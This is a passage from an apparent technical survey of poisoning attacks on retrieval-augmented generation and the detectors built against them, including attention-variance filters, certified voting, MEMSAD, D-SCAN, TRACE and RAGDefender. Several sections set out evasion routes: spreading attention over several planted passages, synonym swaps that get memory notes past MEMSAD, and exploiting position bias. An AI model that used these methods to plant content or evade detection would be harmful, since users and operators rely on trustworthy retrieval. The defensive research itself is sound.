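Xiang and colleagues' results put an upper bound on γ. They retrieved ten passages for each multiple-choice question about current news, had the model answer from each passage separately, and took the most common answer. If the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than the number of planted passages, no planted text can change the result. With one planted passage, they could certify the correct answer for 71% of questions with Mistral 7B and 69% with Llama 2, so γ is at most about 0.3 for these questions, whatever the attacker writes.

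On the same kind of questions, Choudhary and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded against Llama 2 63% of the time. With γ at 0.31, the defender would flag at least 32% of the poisoned sets. Nobody has reported β for this test. Llama 2 answered 79% of the questions correctly when it read all the passages together and 78% when Xiang and colleagues counted separate answers. These figures only narrow β to between 0.01 and 0.43. If β were 0.1, the guaranteed advantage would be 0.11. The bound guarantees no advantage against PoisonedRAG-style passages, which succeeded on 28% of these questions.

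That does not mean such attacks are stealthy. The bound assumes the least favourable overlap between successful attacks and missing majorities, and it considers only one defender. A stronger version counts only the queries on which the attack succeeded. The success rate there is 1 by definition, so

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{s}\ge\tfrac12(1-\beta_s-\gamma_s),$$

where the subscript marks rates measured on those queries alone. If β_s and γ_s are both 0.1, the defender wins at least 90% of these games, even if the attack hardly ever succeeds. However, an attack is likeliest to succeed where honest evidence is thin, so γ_s may be much larger than γ. With an overall γ of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.2, γ_s could be as high as 0.5. A tester should therefore measure both rates again on the successful attacks and not carry them over from all queries.

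### Sets, passages and honest disagreement

The bound applies to sets of passages, so a flag does not identify which passage is responsible. It means only that the system's answer differed from most of the answers produced from single passages. The obvious passages to suspect are those that produce the system's answer on their own, but one of them may be a legitimate article that is correct.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) moves from sets of passages to individual passages, under stronger assumptions. It also generates an answer from each document alone, then uses a second language model to decide which pairs of answers contradict each other, and keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't. Much like Choudhary and colleagues, it argues that a document planted to produce a particular output has to diverge from the benign ones, or it would change nothing. If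 the second model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest group consists of exactly the benign documents.

When the model is imperfect, Shen and colleagues' main theorem allows at most a fifth of the documents to be malicious, and the chance that a malicious document survives shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The theorem also requires that two benign answers appear to contradict each other at a rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of benign documents. For eight benign documents, the limit is about 6%. Both the model's mistakes and real disagreements between honest sources count towards this rate, so sources that often disagree would exceed the limit.

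Disagreement between passages weakens the bound in the same way. Articles from different years give different numbers of finished towers, all correct when published. If the single-passage answers split evenly among these numbers, there may be no majority against the target, and γ rises. If most of the articles are old and the system sensibly follows the newest, the defender flags a clean set, and β rises. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) provides a test set of 500 queries with several valid answers, some supported by more documents than others. On such queries, the system can give an answer that only a minority of the documents support, even without an attack.

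The defender can count letters on multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers can express the same thing in different words, such as "5", "five" and "all but one of the six". A defender who treats these as different answers will find false disagreements and miss real majorities. Xiang and colleagues therefore avoid counting free-text answers directly. Their alternative methods guarantee a correct short answer for only 26% to 38% of questions, though those figures do not convert directly into γ.

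### Questions that no single passage answers

The bound fails completely on some questions, such as how old the architect of the Sagrada Familia was when its construction began. One passage may give his date of birth and another the date construction began, so the model needs both to answer. A planted passage can state a complete false answer on its own.

If the defender ignores replies of "I don't know", the target answer is the only one left, and γ is close to 1. If the defender counts "I don't know" as an answer, it becomes the majority answer for the clean set as well, so the defender flags the clean set whenever the system answers correctly, and β is close to 1. Either way, the limit on a is close to 1 or above it, so an attack can succeed on almost every query without exceeding that limit.

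HotpotQA consists largely of questions like this, written to require two Wikipedia articles. Choudhary and colleagues report that single-passage answers to them are always "I don't know". In their tests of undefended systems, with one poisoned passage in ten and Wikipedia as the database, PoisonedRAG-style passages succeeded on 58% to 75% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the model, compared with 35% to 50% for Natural Questions. The attack thus did best on the questions for which this bound gives no protection. A different defender, such as one who measures influence while the model reads all the passages together, might still detect it.

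### What Choudhary and colleagues argue and what they demonstrate

Choudhary and colleagues describe the trade-off between success and stealth as fundamental. In the abstract, they claim that a few passages that control the response must bias the model more than the benign ones do, which inherently compromises stealth. In the introduction, they suggest only that overriding the benign passages may require detectable differences. The paper contains no theorem that connects an attack's success rate to a defender's advantage.

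Choudhary and colleagues report measurements, including an average win rate of 0.78 against existing attacks. They write that "our analysis is empirical" and that attention, which they use as a signal, is not a causal measure of influence. They add that attacks designed without knowledge of this signal tend to leave traces as a side effect. This is strong evidence about those attacks but weaker evidence about an attacker who tries to avoid leaving traces, and the researchers' own attempts at such an attack partly succeeded.

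When β and γ are small, the bound applies to every attack, including those designed to evade this test, which gives the word "fundamental" a definite meaning. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a difference might exist but take too long to find. The bound answers that question for these cases, because thirteen runs of the model are enough to find the difference. Where honest sources disagree or the answer must be combined from several passages, the trade-off may still hold, but neither the bound nor the measurements prove it.

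## Measuring influence through attention

Comparing single-passage answers fails on questions that need two passages at once, and leave-one-out takes k + 1 runs of the model. Choudhary and colleagues instead estimate influence from a single run on all the passages together, using the attention weights that the model already computes as it generates an answer.

### What an attention weight is

Language models of the usual kind, called transformers, represent every token as a vector. To choose the next token of an answer, the model updates the vector at the current position by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Attention weights set the proportions of this mixture. The model compares a vector u for the current position with a vector h_j for each earlier token j, both with d entries, and gives token j the weight

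$$w_j=\frac{\exp(u\cdot h_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_i \exp(u\cdot h_i/\sqrt d)}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a token with a weight of 0.3 supplies three tenths of the mixture. A model about to write "3" as the number of finished towers might give a high weight to the "3" in the planted passage.

The model computes attention weights many times for each new token. It has a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which compute their own weights in parallel. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 512 weights between any two tokens.

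### From weights to passage scores

Choudhary and colleagues turn these weights into one number per passage, the normalized passage attention score (NPAS), in four steps:

1. Average each weight over all layers and heads. Call the result A_ij, the average attention from the i-th token of the answer to the j-th token of the input.
2. For each input token, add up A_ij over all l tokens of the answer.
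3. In each passage z_t, keep the α tokens with the highest totals, Top_α(z_t), and add those totals together.
4. Divide by the sum of these scores over all k passages, and express the result as a percentage.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\ \sum_{j\in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)}A_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{NPAS}_\alpha(z_t)=100\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{k}\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_s)}.$$

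Suppose the answer is a single token, and the kept tokens have a total attention weight of 0.14 in the planted passage and 0.04 in each of the nine benign passages. The ten weights sum to 0.50, so the planted passage has an NPAS of 28% and each benign passage has 8%. The other half of the attention went to the instruction, the question and the tokens that step 3 dropped.

The division in step 4 makes queries comparable, because a twenty-token answer produces larger sums than a one-token answer. It also excludes attention to text outside the passages. The first few tokens of a prompt often receive a lot of attention whatever they mean, an effect known as attention sinks that *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes. In a RAG prompt, those tokens usually belong to the standing instruction, so they don't affect the shares.

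### How many tokens to count

Ideally, α would equal the number of heavily attended tokens in the planted passage, which tends to grow with the length of the target answer. A defender doesn't know that number, so Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and α = ∞, meaning all tokens.

Summing attention over all tokens favours long passages, because each extra token adds a little. In tests on RealtimeQA, PoisonedRAG-style passages averaged 391 characters and benign ones 193, partly because each planted passage contained its text twice. If the model gave every character the same attention, one planted passage in a set of ten would receive 18% of the total, compared with an equal share of 10%. Injected instructions for the same questions averaged 193 characters, the same as benign passages, so their length gave them no advantage.

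With α = 5, a passage's score counts only the five tokens in it that receive the most attention. Choudhary and colleagues call the score invariant to length, which is slightly too strong, because a passage that states its false claim twice contains two copies of each important word, and these can fill more of the top five places.

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) also found that counting only a few tokens helps. Their method traces an answer back to the texts responsible for it, and it worked best when it counted 5 to 10 tokens per text. They noticed that attention within a text concentrates on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops, and they suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather information about the whole sentence. The tokens that receive the most attention therefore may not be the words that state the answer.

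### The variance rule

In the distinguishing game, the defender runs the model on both retrieved sets, computes the NPAS of every passage, and names the set whose scores have the higher variance. For ten passages the average score is always 10%, so

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\big(\mathrm{NPAS}(z_t)-10\big)^2.$$

If each of ten passages gets 10% of the attention, the variance is 0. If one gets 28% and the other nine get 8% each, the variance is (18² + 9 × 2²)/10 = 36. The defender would say that the second set is poisoned.

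Choudhary and colleagues' Attention-Variance Filter has only one set to examine, so it needs a threshold. They use 26.2, which is the mean plus one standard deviation of the variance for clean RealtimeQA sets, computed with Llama 2 and counting all tokens. The set with variance 36 is above this threshold.

To find the share at which one passage crosses it, suppose that passage has x% and the others divide the rest equally. Each of the other nine is then (x − 10)/9 below the average, and the variance simplifies to

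$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{(x-10)^2}{9}.$$

Setting this equal to 26.2 gives x ≈ 25.4%. For a given x, the variance is lowest when the other nine passages have equal shares, so any set in which one passage has more than 25.4% is over the threshold. Some sets without such a passage are over it too. Two passages at 22% and eight at 7% also give a variance of 36, so we can't tell from the variance alone how many passages dominate.

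These figures use the population variance, which divides by the number of passages. Choudhary and colleagues don't say whether they used this or the sample variance, which divides by one less and is the default in PyTorch, their software library. With the sample variance, the example gives 40, and one passage crosses the threshold at 24.6%. Anyone who reuses the published threshold should check which variance their code computes.

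The sensitivity of the 26.2 threshold also depends on k, the number of passages retrieved. For k passages, the formula is (x − 100/k)²/(k − 1). With five passages, a passage crosses the threshold when it receives 30.2% of the attention, one and a half times an equal share. With fifty, it would need 37.8%, about nineteen times an equal share, so the same threshold would be far less sensitive.

### Position in the prompt

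A passage's share of attention depends partly on its position in the prompt. In clean sets, Choudhary and colleagues found nearly equal scores at all positions, with slightly higher scores near the end, closest to the answer. According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, other work has found a U-shaped pattern in long inputs, with extra attention at both ends regardless of relevance. *Attention Basin* (2025) uses position to improve answers by placing the most relevant documents where the model attends most.

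This bias can make the defender lose a game. Suppose the last passage of the clean set has 19% of the attention and the other nine have 9% each, for a variance of 9. The attacker's passage replaces one of those nine and gets 15%, the last passage drops to 15%, and the remaining eight have 8.75% each. The planted passage has one and a half times an equal share, but the variance has fallen to 6.25, so the defender names the clean set as the poisoned one. The defender can also lose this way when a benign passage has a high share because it is the most informative.

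Choudhary and colleagues randomized the planted passage's position when they tested existing attacks. Their filter also sorts the passages by attention before scoring them, which reduces the bias.

### Where the attention goes

The variance rule works only if a planted passage that controls the answer receives extra attention. Choudhary and colleagues checked this by comparing, for each successful attack, the highest attention weight of any token in the poisoned passage with the highest in a benign passage. The averages below cover PoisonedRAG-style passages and injected instructions, and appear to be percentages of the total attention on the retrieved set.

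| Questions | Mistral 7B, benign | Mistral 7B, poisoned | Llama 2, benign | Llama 2, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 0.37 | 1.65 | 0.67 | 2.10 |
| RealtimeQA | 0.66 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 2.50 |
| Natural Questions | 1.26 | 3.30 | 0.71 | 2.68 |

The top token in the poisoned passage received between 2.6 and 6 times as much attention as its benign counterpart. In the Sagrada Familia example, the heavily attended tokens included "3", "of" and "6", and they received more attention than many benign passages did in total. Only "3" carries the target answer, while "6" is the number of planned towers given in the question.

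In all of these cases the model had given the attacker's answer, so the benign passages supported a different one. A benign passage would presumably draw attention in the same way if it contained the answer the model gave. In a clean set, however, several passages should contain that answer, and the attention divides among them. The variance rule therefore relies on the same redundancy assumption as the leave-one-out test.

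*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the basic pattern, finding that attention concentrates on poisoned documents even when each document's total attention is divided by its length.

Attention also divides among planted passages when there are several. If m tokens have identical vectors h_j, they receive identical weights, so none of those weights can exceed 1/m. Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit for tokens that are similar but not identical. They also found that the highest weight fell as they replaced clean texts with more PoisonedRAG passages. Dividing the attention can hide an attack from the variance rule. If one of ten passages is planted and takes 60% of the attention, the variance is at least 278. If four of the ten are planted and split the same 60% equally, and the other six split the rest equally, the variance is about 17, well below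 the threshold.

### Whether attention measures influence

A token can have a high weight without affecting the answer. Token j adds w_j v_j to the mixture, where w_j is its weight and the vector v_j holds the information that the token passes on. *Warranted Attention* (2026) explains that whether this contribution helps a particular answer depends on the direction of v_j, the other tokens and later processing. Two tokens with the same weight can push the model towards different answers.

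The objection dates from Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, which estimates how much a small change to an input would alter the output. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that this early debate mostly concerned classifiers, not models that write text.

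Choudhary and colleagues chose attention as a proxy for influence because it takes little compute to measure, and they do not claim that attention shows causation. They chose a plain average across heads and layers because it is stable and simple.

The best recent evidence for measuring influence through attention comes from Wang and colleagues, who planted five PoisonedRAG passages in the database and retrieved fifty texts per question. They used each method to pick the five texts most responsible for the answer. If the picks were random, about 10% would be planted texts. With plain average attention, 75% to 87% were planted, depending on the question set, compared with 24% to 34% for leave-one-out.

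However, the task was unusually hard for leave-one-out because the planted passages repeated the same falsehood. Scoring each text by how strongly it supported the answer on its own worked about as well as attention, at 74% to 87%. The experiment also scored methods on finding planted texts, which may not have caused the answer.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, provide the strongest recent evidence against using attention to measure influence. They gave models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and measured how far each removal moved the model towards yes or no. Average attention explained almost none of the variation in these effects, with a median r² of 0.002, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. On other classification tasks, comparable figures were below 0.05.

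That result is weaker evidence against NPAS than it looks. The effects in the formula are positive for one answer and negative for the other, while attention weights are never negative. If sentences supporting yes and sentences supporting no both drew attention, the linear correlation could be close to zero even if attention tracked the size of every effect. Most of the tests also compare one model's attention with another model's effects. The words "yes" and "no" need not appear in the passage, whereas a RAG system often takes its answer directly from a retrieved text.

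Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, help to explain why the results conflict by showing that attention heads differ greatly in how well they predict the effect of removing a piece of text. When a model answered a question about the distances of field goals in a football match, one head attended to the three distances in the text, while others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging attention equally over all heads predicted the effects of removal quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They then learned a separate coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals per example. With these coefficients, attention performed about as well as methods that require many removals for every new answer.

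So attention contains information about influence, but the plain average in NPAS can lose much of it, depending on the model. Learned coefficients may not transfer to new tasks, though. When Wang and colleagues tried this method with its default settings, it was better than the plain average at finding injected instructions but worse at finding PoisonedRAG passages.

A defender can win the game without a causal measure, because comparing variances will work if planted passages draw extra attention for any reason. The claim that attackers cannot avoid leaving this trace is stronger. It requires that a passage cannot control the answer without drawing extra attention. None of these experiments establishes that, and the partial success of Choudhary and colleagues' own evasive attacks is evidence against it.

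### When the deployed model is closed

The companies behind closed models such as GPT-4o do not release attention weights. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues therefore used an auxiliary model, the open Mistral 7B, to compute the attention scores.

Wang and colleagues give the open auxiliary model both the prompt and the closed model's answer, then measure attention from that answer. If the auxiliary model wrote its own answer, it might answer 5 where GPT-4o answered 3, and its attention might then go to the passages that support 5.

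They tested this on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B as the auxiliary model and three planted passages per question. Their full method averages attention scores over thirty random subsets of the texts and picks the five texts most likely to be planted. It found 97% of the planted passages when GPT-5 or Llama 3.1 8B itself had written the answers, 99% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 93% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing the five texts cut the attack success rate against GPT-5 from 42% to 4%, the same rate as with no attack. The test assumes that an investigator already knows an answer is wrong, and at least two of the five texts picked for each question are not planted, so these figures do not show how often the method would flag a set with no planted passages.

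Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention was very similar across the open models they compared, with a median r² of 0.904, so the choice of auxiliary model may make little difference to the scores. But the effects of removing a sentence agreed much less, with a median of about 0.40 both among open models and between open and closed ones. An auxiliary model's attention may therefore not show which sentences another model's answer depends on, even if both models attend to the same ones.

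Agreement was higher when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In the third of prompts with the strongest such support, removal tests on Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. A single planted passage that supplies the whole false answer resembles the prompts with strong support, although these tests used removal rather than attention.

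Using an auxiliary model also weakens the argument that control must leave a trace, because that argument concerns influence within a single model. A passage might control GPT-4o's answer and still receive little attention in Mistral. The defender has to assume that any passage that influences the deployed model will also stand out in the auxiliary one, and an attacker who knows the auxiliary model can search for exceptions.

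## Other signals a defender can use

An attack is τ-stealthy only if it escapes every efficient defender, not just one that checks whether a passage draws extra attention. Other defenders can examine a passage's wording, its closeness to the query, the model's behaviour as it writes, or the agreement between passages. Some of these signals reflect control of the answer, while others reflect things that attackers often do but could avoid.

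### The wording of a passage

The simplest perplexity filter removes the retrieved passage with the highest perplexity. A passage can control an answer without being badly written, so this filter catches only poison that happens to read oddly.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter with one poisoned passage in ten, on three models and three question sets. The success rate of injected instructions fell in all nine settings, by 43% to 95% of its original value. The success rate of PoisonedRAG-style passages, which a language model writes, rose slightly in eight of the nine. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, it rose from 23.4% to 25.0%. The increases are small enough to be noise, but there is also an obvious explanation. The filter always removes one passage, and if it removes an unpoisoned one, the poison stays and there is less evidence against it.

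A perplexity filter did even worse in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025). On Natural Questions, it flagged 59% of PoisonedRAG texts and 70% of clean ones, but only 20% of clean texts when there was no attack. A text's perplexity doesn't depend on the texts around it, so either the threshold or the selection of clean texts presumably changed between the two tests, which makes the 70% hard to interpret.

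Cheng and colleagues' own filter is named RAGuard, like Kumar and colleagues' leave-one-out filter, but it works differently. It splits each text into two parts and computes the logarithm of the perplexity of each. It then compares the results with those for 1,000 texts sampled from the database, and flags the text if the difference between its two values is in the top or bottom 2.5%, or if the higher value is in the top 2.5%. Together with a check on similarity to the query, this caught 96% of PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

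However, Cheng and colleagues tested the version of the attack in which the attacker knows the retriever and can optimise text for it. The optimised words probably read differently from the rest of the passage, which would explain why splitting the text helps so much. A passage that is fluent throughout would lack this contrast.

### Closeness to the query

The retriever selects a planted passage only if it matches the query well, so an unusually close match could be a warning sign. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that store notes from earlier sessions and retrieve them later. It screens each new note before the agent stores it. In its basic form, it compares the note's vector with the vectors of recent queries and takes the highest similarity as an anomaly score. It rejects the note if the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for a sample of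 benign notes.

If e is the note's vector, H is the set of recent query vectors, and all vectors have length one, the highest similarity is

$$R(e)=\max_{q\in H} e\cdot q.$$

Gowda's theorem covers any anomaly score D = g(R), where g is differentiable and has a positive slope everywhere. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla D = g'(R)\,\nabla R,$$

so any small change to the vector that lowers the anomaly score also lowers the similarity that the retriever uses. Gowda also argues the converse: if a score does not always increase with R, an attacker can move continuously to a vector with higher similarity and a lower anomaly score.

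The theorem assumes that the history contains the query under attack, or one very like it, and that the change is continuous. But attackers change words, and each new word makes the vector jump. Gowda acknowledges this gap and tests it by replacing about four or five words per note with synonyms. Between 80% and 100% of the poisoned notes then got past MEMSAD, with no loss in retrieval.

That overstates what the synonyms achieved. Gowda also proves that if each replacement moves the vector by at most ε, then r replacements change the anomaly score by at most rε, which was about 0.02 in these tests. Synonyms can therefore get a note past the detector only if its score was already close to the threshold. MEMSAD also missed many of the original notes. For an attack called InjecMEM, it caught 20% of the original notes and none of the altered ones.

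More basically, the theorem is about a note's similarity score, but Gowda draws a conclusion about its rank. Suppose a planted note has a similarity of 0.78 and the lowest score among the retrieved notes is 0.60. The planted note's score can fall to 0.65 and the retriever will still select it. The defender could lower the rejection threshold to 0.60, but would then reject the honest notes that the agent most needs, because they are close to the query too. Similarity can expose a passage that matches the query better than honest passages do. But changing "5" to "3" in a sentence about finished towers hardly moves its vector, so similarity can't show which of two equally relevant passages is false.

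The theorem also doesn't cover the score that MEMSAD uses in practice, which averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all recent queries. Gowda argues that a weaker form of the result still holds if the gradients of these two quantities are not too strongly opposed. That condition isn't sufficient, because unless the gradients of the combined score and R point in exactly the same direction, some small change lowers the combined score and raises R. By Gowda's own converse, an attacker can evade such a score.

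In tests on 1,000 synthetic notes, MEMSAD raised no false alarms but caught only 40% of the notes from one attack, 20% from another and none from a third, AgentPoison, which depends on a special phrase in the user's query. After Gowda calibrated MEMSAD on queries containing that phrase, it caught all of the AgentPoison notes, so the method depends heavily on having the right queries in its history.

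A defender in the distinguishing game has the query itself and doesn't need a history. Choudhary and colleagues tested a similar defence using rerankers, which are separate models that score how relevant each passage is to the query. They removed the passage with the highest score, the reverse of a reranker's normal use. With the reranker ColBERTv2, PoisonedRAG-style passages succeeded on 1% to 13% of queries, compared with 5% to 30% without a defence. However, this rule also removes the most relevant honest passage from every clean set.

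A threshold would avoid that drawback if the defender chose the right reference group. Cheng and colleagues describe a similarity threshold based on texts drawn at random from the database, set to exclude the top 2.5%. In a database of 2.7 million texts, that is about 67,000 texts, so practically everything the retriever returns would exceed the threshold. Their low false-positive rate suggests they set it differently in practice. Honest passages retrieved for similar queries would be a better reference group.

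### The model's behaviour as it answers

Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B became more certain when a planted passage contradicted the others. When the retrieved set contained poison, its answer tokens had a higher average probability, and ten sampled answers to the same question were more alike. A filter that flags uncertain answers would therefore tend to pass the poisoned ones. These questions required facts from several documents, so part of the difference may be that copying a complete false answer is easier than combining two true facts.

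Their detector, D-SCAN, uses attention. For each document, it adds up the attention from the answer and divides by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares w₁, …, w_K that sum to 1 and computes their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\log w_k.$$

Five documents with equal shares of attention have an entropy of 1.61. If two planted documents take 40% each and the other three split the rest equally, the entropy falls to 1.27. Ren and colleagues call this fall attention collapse. As attention becomes more uneven, entropy falls and the variance of NPAS rises, so both measures depend on poison's tendency to draw attention. D-SCAN differs because it feeds entropy, variance and density, measured for both documents and individual tokens, into a linear classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples.

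Ren and colleagues tested it on sets of five documents, two of which were PoisonedRAG passages. The AUROC on three question sets was 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 with ten sampled answers per question, and 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88 with one. All three question sets, including HotpotQA, contain questions that need several documents to answer. This is evidence that a defender can detect poison on questions where comparing single-passage answers fails.

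These results are weaker evidence that the defender needs to look inside the model. Ren and colleagues also prompted ordinary language models to spot poisoned contexts without any training. Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, close to D-SCAN's result with one answer, but Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance.

D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, though it did better on successful ones. This helps an operator who wants to remove poison before it does harm. However, it means that attention depends partly on the presence of poisoned passages and not only on their control of the answer.

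Gradients offer another way to look inside the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how strongly a small change to a token's vector x_i would affect the probability of a phrase y:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big\rVert_2.$$

Their detector, TRACE, works in two stages:

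1. It sets y to the stock phrase "Yes, the answer is:" and finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that recur in at least four documents.
2. It uses each of these phrases as y and repeats the measurement. If the same influential text recurs in at least three documents, it raises an alarm.

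With these settings, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned sets and 13% of clean ones. In 81% of the attacks, it also recovered at least part of the target answer, which gives an investigator something specific to check. When TRACE did not ignore punctuation, its false-positive rate rose to 73%.

These figures provide little information about attacks with one planted passage. Chen and colleagues planted five passages per question and retrieved five, so most or all of the retrieved documents were usually poisoned. A phrase that appears in only one document can't meet a threshold of four, and they exclude single-document poisoning from TRACE's scope. Honest passages that agree with each other can meet the threshold. On 17 clean sets chosen because at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate was 39%, and in most of these false alarms TRACE had picked out the correct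 answer. TRACE detects that several documents push the model towards the same phrase, whether or not the phrase is true.

### Agreement between passages

Certified Robust RAG, by Xiang and colleagues, aims to keep a small number of passages from controlling the answer. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system combines the answers so that each has limited effect. For multiple-choice questions, it uses the vote described earlier, which one planted passage can't overturn if an answer leads by at least two votes among the other passages.

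For short written answers, one version counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords, and has the model answer the question from the rest without seeing the passages. With Xiang and colleagues' default settings, if at least six of the ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. A single planted passage then can't add a keyword that no honest answer contains. It can only affect whether keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer are kept. If five or fewer passages produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so the attacker's keyword is kept.

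Another version combines the separate runs as the model writes. At each step, it adds up each possible next token's probabilities across the runs. Since no probability exceeds 1, a planted passage can raise a token's total by at most 1.

The guarantee applies to one query at a time. A query is certified if the final answer is correct whatever text the attacker puts in a given number of passages. The tester doesn't have to try any attacks, because the limits on each passage leave a manageable number of outcomes to check. This check requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so a tester can use it to measure what share of a test set is safe, but an operator can't use it to check a live query. The method also doesn't identify poisoned sets. To play the distinguishing game, a defender has to compare the separate answers with an undefended system's answer, as in the bound on success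 and stealth.

Choudhary and colleagues put the computation at k times that of an ordinary RAG system, since the model runs once for each of the k passages. Waiting time increases less, because each run processes only one passage. With ten passages, Xiang and colleagues measured 1.16 to 3.65 times the usual time.

Questions that need several passages are a more serious problem. Choudhary and colleagues report that when every separate answer is "I don't know", the keyword version discards all the passages and the model answers from memory. This did surprisingly little harm on clean HotpotQA questions, where Mistral 7B answered 59% correctly with the keyword version and 51% with no defence. The model evidently knew many of the answers already. Under attack, though, the planted passage may be the only one that produces an answer, and its keywords then go straight into the final step. Xiang and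 colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones. They also allow several passages per run, but this leaves fewer separate answers, so one planted passage corrupts a larger share of them.

RAGDefender, introduced in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), looks for suspicious agreement among the retrieved passages. Passages that promote the same falsehood tend to share vocabulary and have similar vectors. The method first estimates how many passages are poisoned. For questions that one passage can answer, it divides the retrieved set into two clusters and counts the passages that contain more than half of the set's most distinctive terms. If more than half of the passages do, the estimate is the size of the larger cluster. Otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one. For questions that need several passages, the estimate is the number of passages that are unusually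 similar to the rest. RAGDefender then removes that many passages, starting with those that appear most often among the most similar pairs.

On Natural Questions, with four poisoned passages for every benign one, this reduced the attack success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. Certified Robust RAG reduced it only to 69%, which is unsurprising because its guarantee requires most passages to be benign. A defender can therefore sometimes succeed even when most passages are poisoned, provided that the poisoned passages resemble each other more than the benign ones do.

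With only one planted passage, this signal may single out clean passages, because the most similar pair in the set could easily be two accurate reports of the same fact. The method of Kim and colleagues also always forms two clusters, so for questions that one passage can answer, it removes at least one passage even from a clean set. Cheng and colleagues found that TrustRAG, the clustering defence that *CamoDocs* was tested against, caught 94% of PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions but also flagged 55% of the clean ones.

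### What each signal requires

| Defence | Access to a model | Extra work per query | Clean data | Poison in the tests described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Token probabilities from any open model | One scoring pass per passage | Only for a fixed threshold | 1 of 10 passages |
| MEMSAD | Embedding model | None; it screens notes before storage | Benign notes and past queries | 5 to 15 notes added to 1,000 |
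| D-SCAN | Attention weights | None with one answer | Labelled clean and poisoned sets | 2 of 5 passages |
| TRACE | Gradients | Gradient calculations for each document and candidate phrase | None, apart from tuning thresholds | 5 planted, 5 retrieved |
| Certified Robust RAG | Answers only, or token probabilities in one version | k short runs | None, apart from tuning | 1 of 10 passages |
| RAGDefender | Embedding model | No runs of the language model | None | 4 poisoned per benign passage |

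The operator of a closed model can use most of these defences directly but needs an open model as a substitute to run D-SCAN and TRACE. The rules of the distinguishing game allow everything in the table, including a small sample of benign passages, except MEMSAD's record of past queries. The query itself can replace that record.

The choice between these signals depends more on the number of planted passages than on how much computation each signal takes. Uneven attention and a mismatch with the separate answers are the natural signs of a single planted passage. An attacker can weaken the attention signal by planting several passages, but if they repeat the same claim in similar words, RAGDefender and TRACE may detect them more easily.

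## Playing the game and turning the test into a filter

An attacker who plants a single passage can't divide the model's attention among several copies of a falsehood. Choudhary and colleagues ran the distinguishing game with one poisoned passage among ten. Their defender guesses that the poisoned set is the one whose attention scores have the higher variance.

The experiments used 100 queries from each of three question sets: Natural Questions, RealtimeQA with short answers, and RealtimeQA as multiple choice. The ten passages for each query came from Google Search, and the poisoned passage went into a random position. The attacks were PoisonedRAG-style passages and injected instructions. The four open models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

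The defender won 78% of the games on average. This average covers 72 win rates, one for each combination of model, question set, attack and α, and they range from 41% to 99%. Here α is the number of tokens that count towards a passage's score (five, ten or all of them). The table shows the win rates averaged over the four models and three values of α.

| Questions | Injected instructions | PoisonedRAG-style passages |
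|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| RealtimeQA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The overall average gives every combination the same weight, although one attack succeeded on 88% of queries and another on fewer than 3%. Weighting each win rate by the attack's success rate raises the average to about 0.83. The defender therefore tended to do better against more successful attacks, which fits the idea that control and stealth conflict.

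### Win rates below one half

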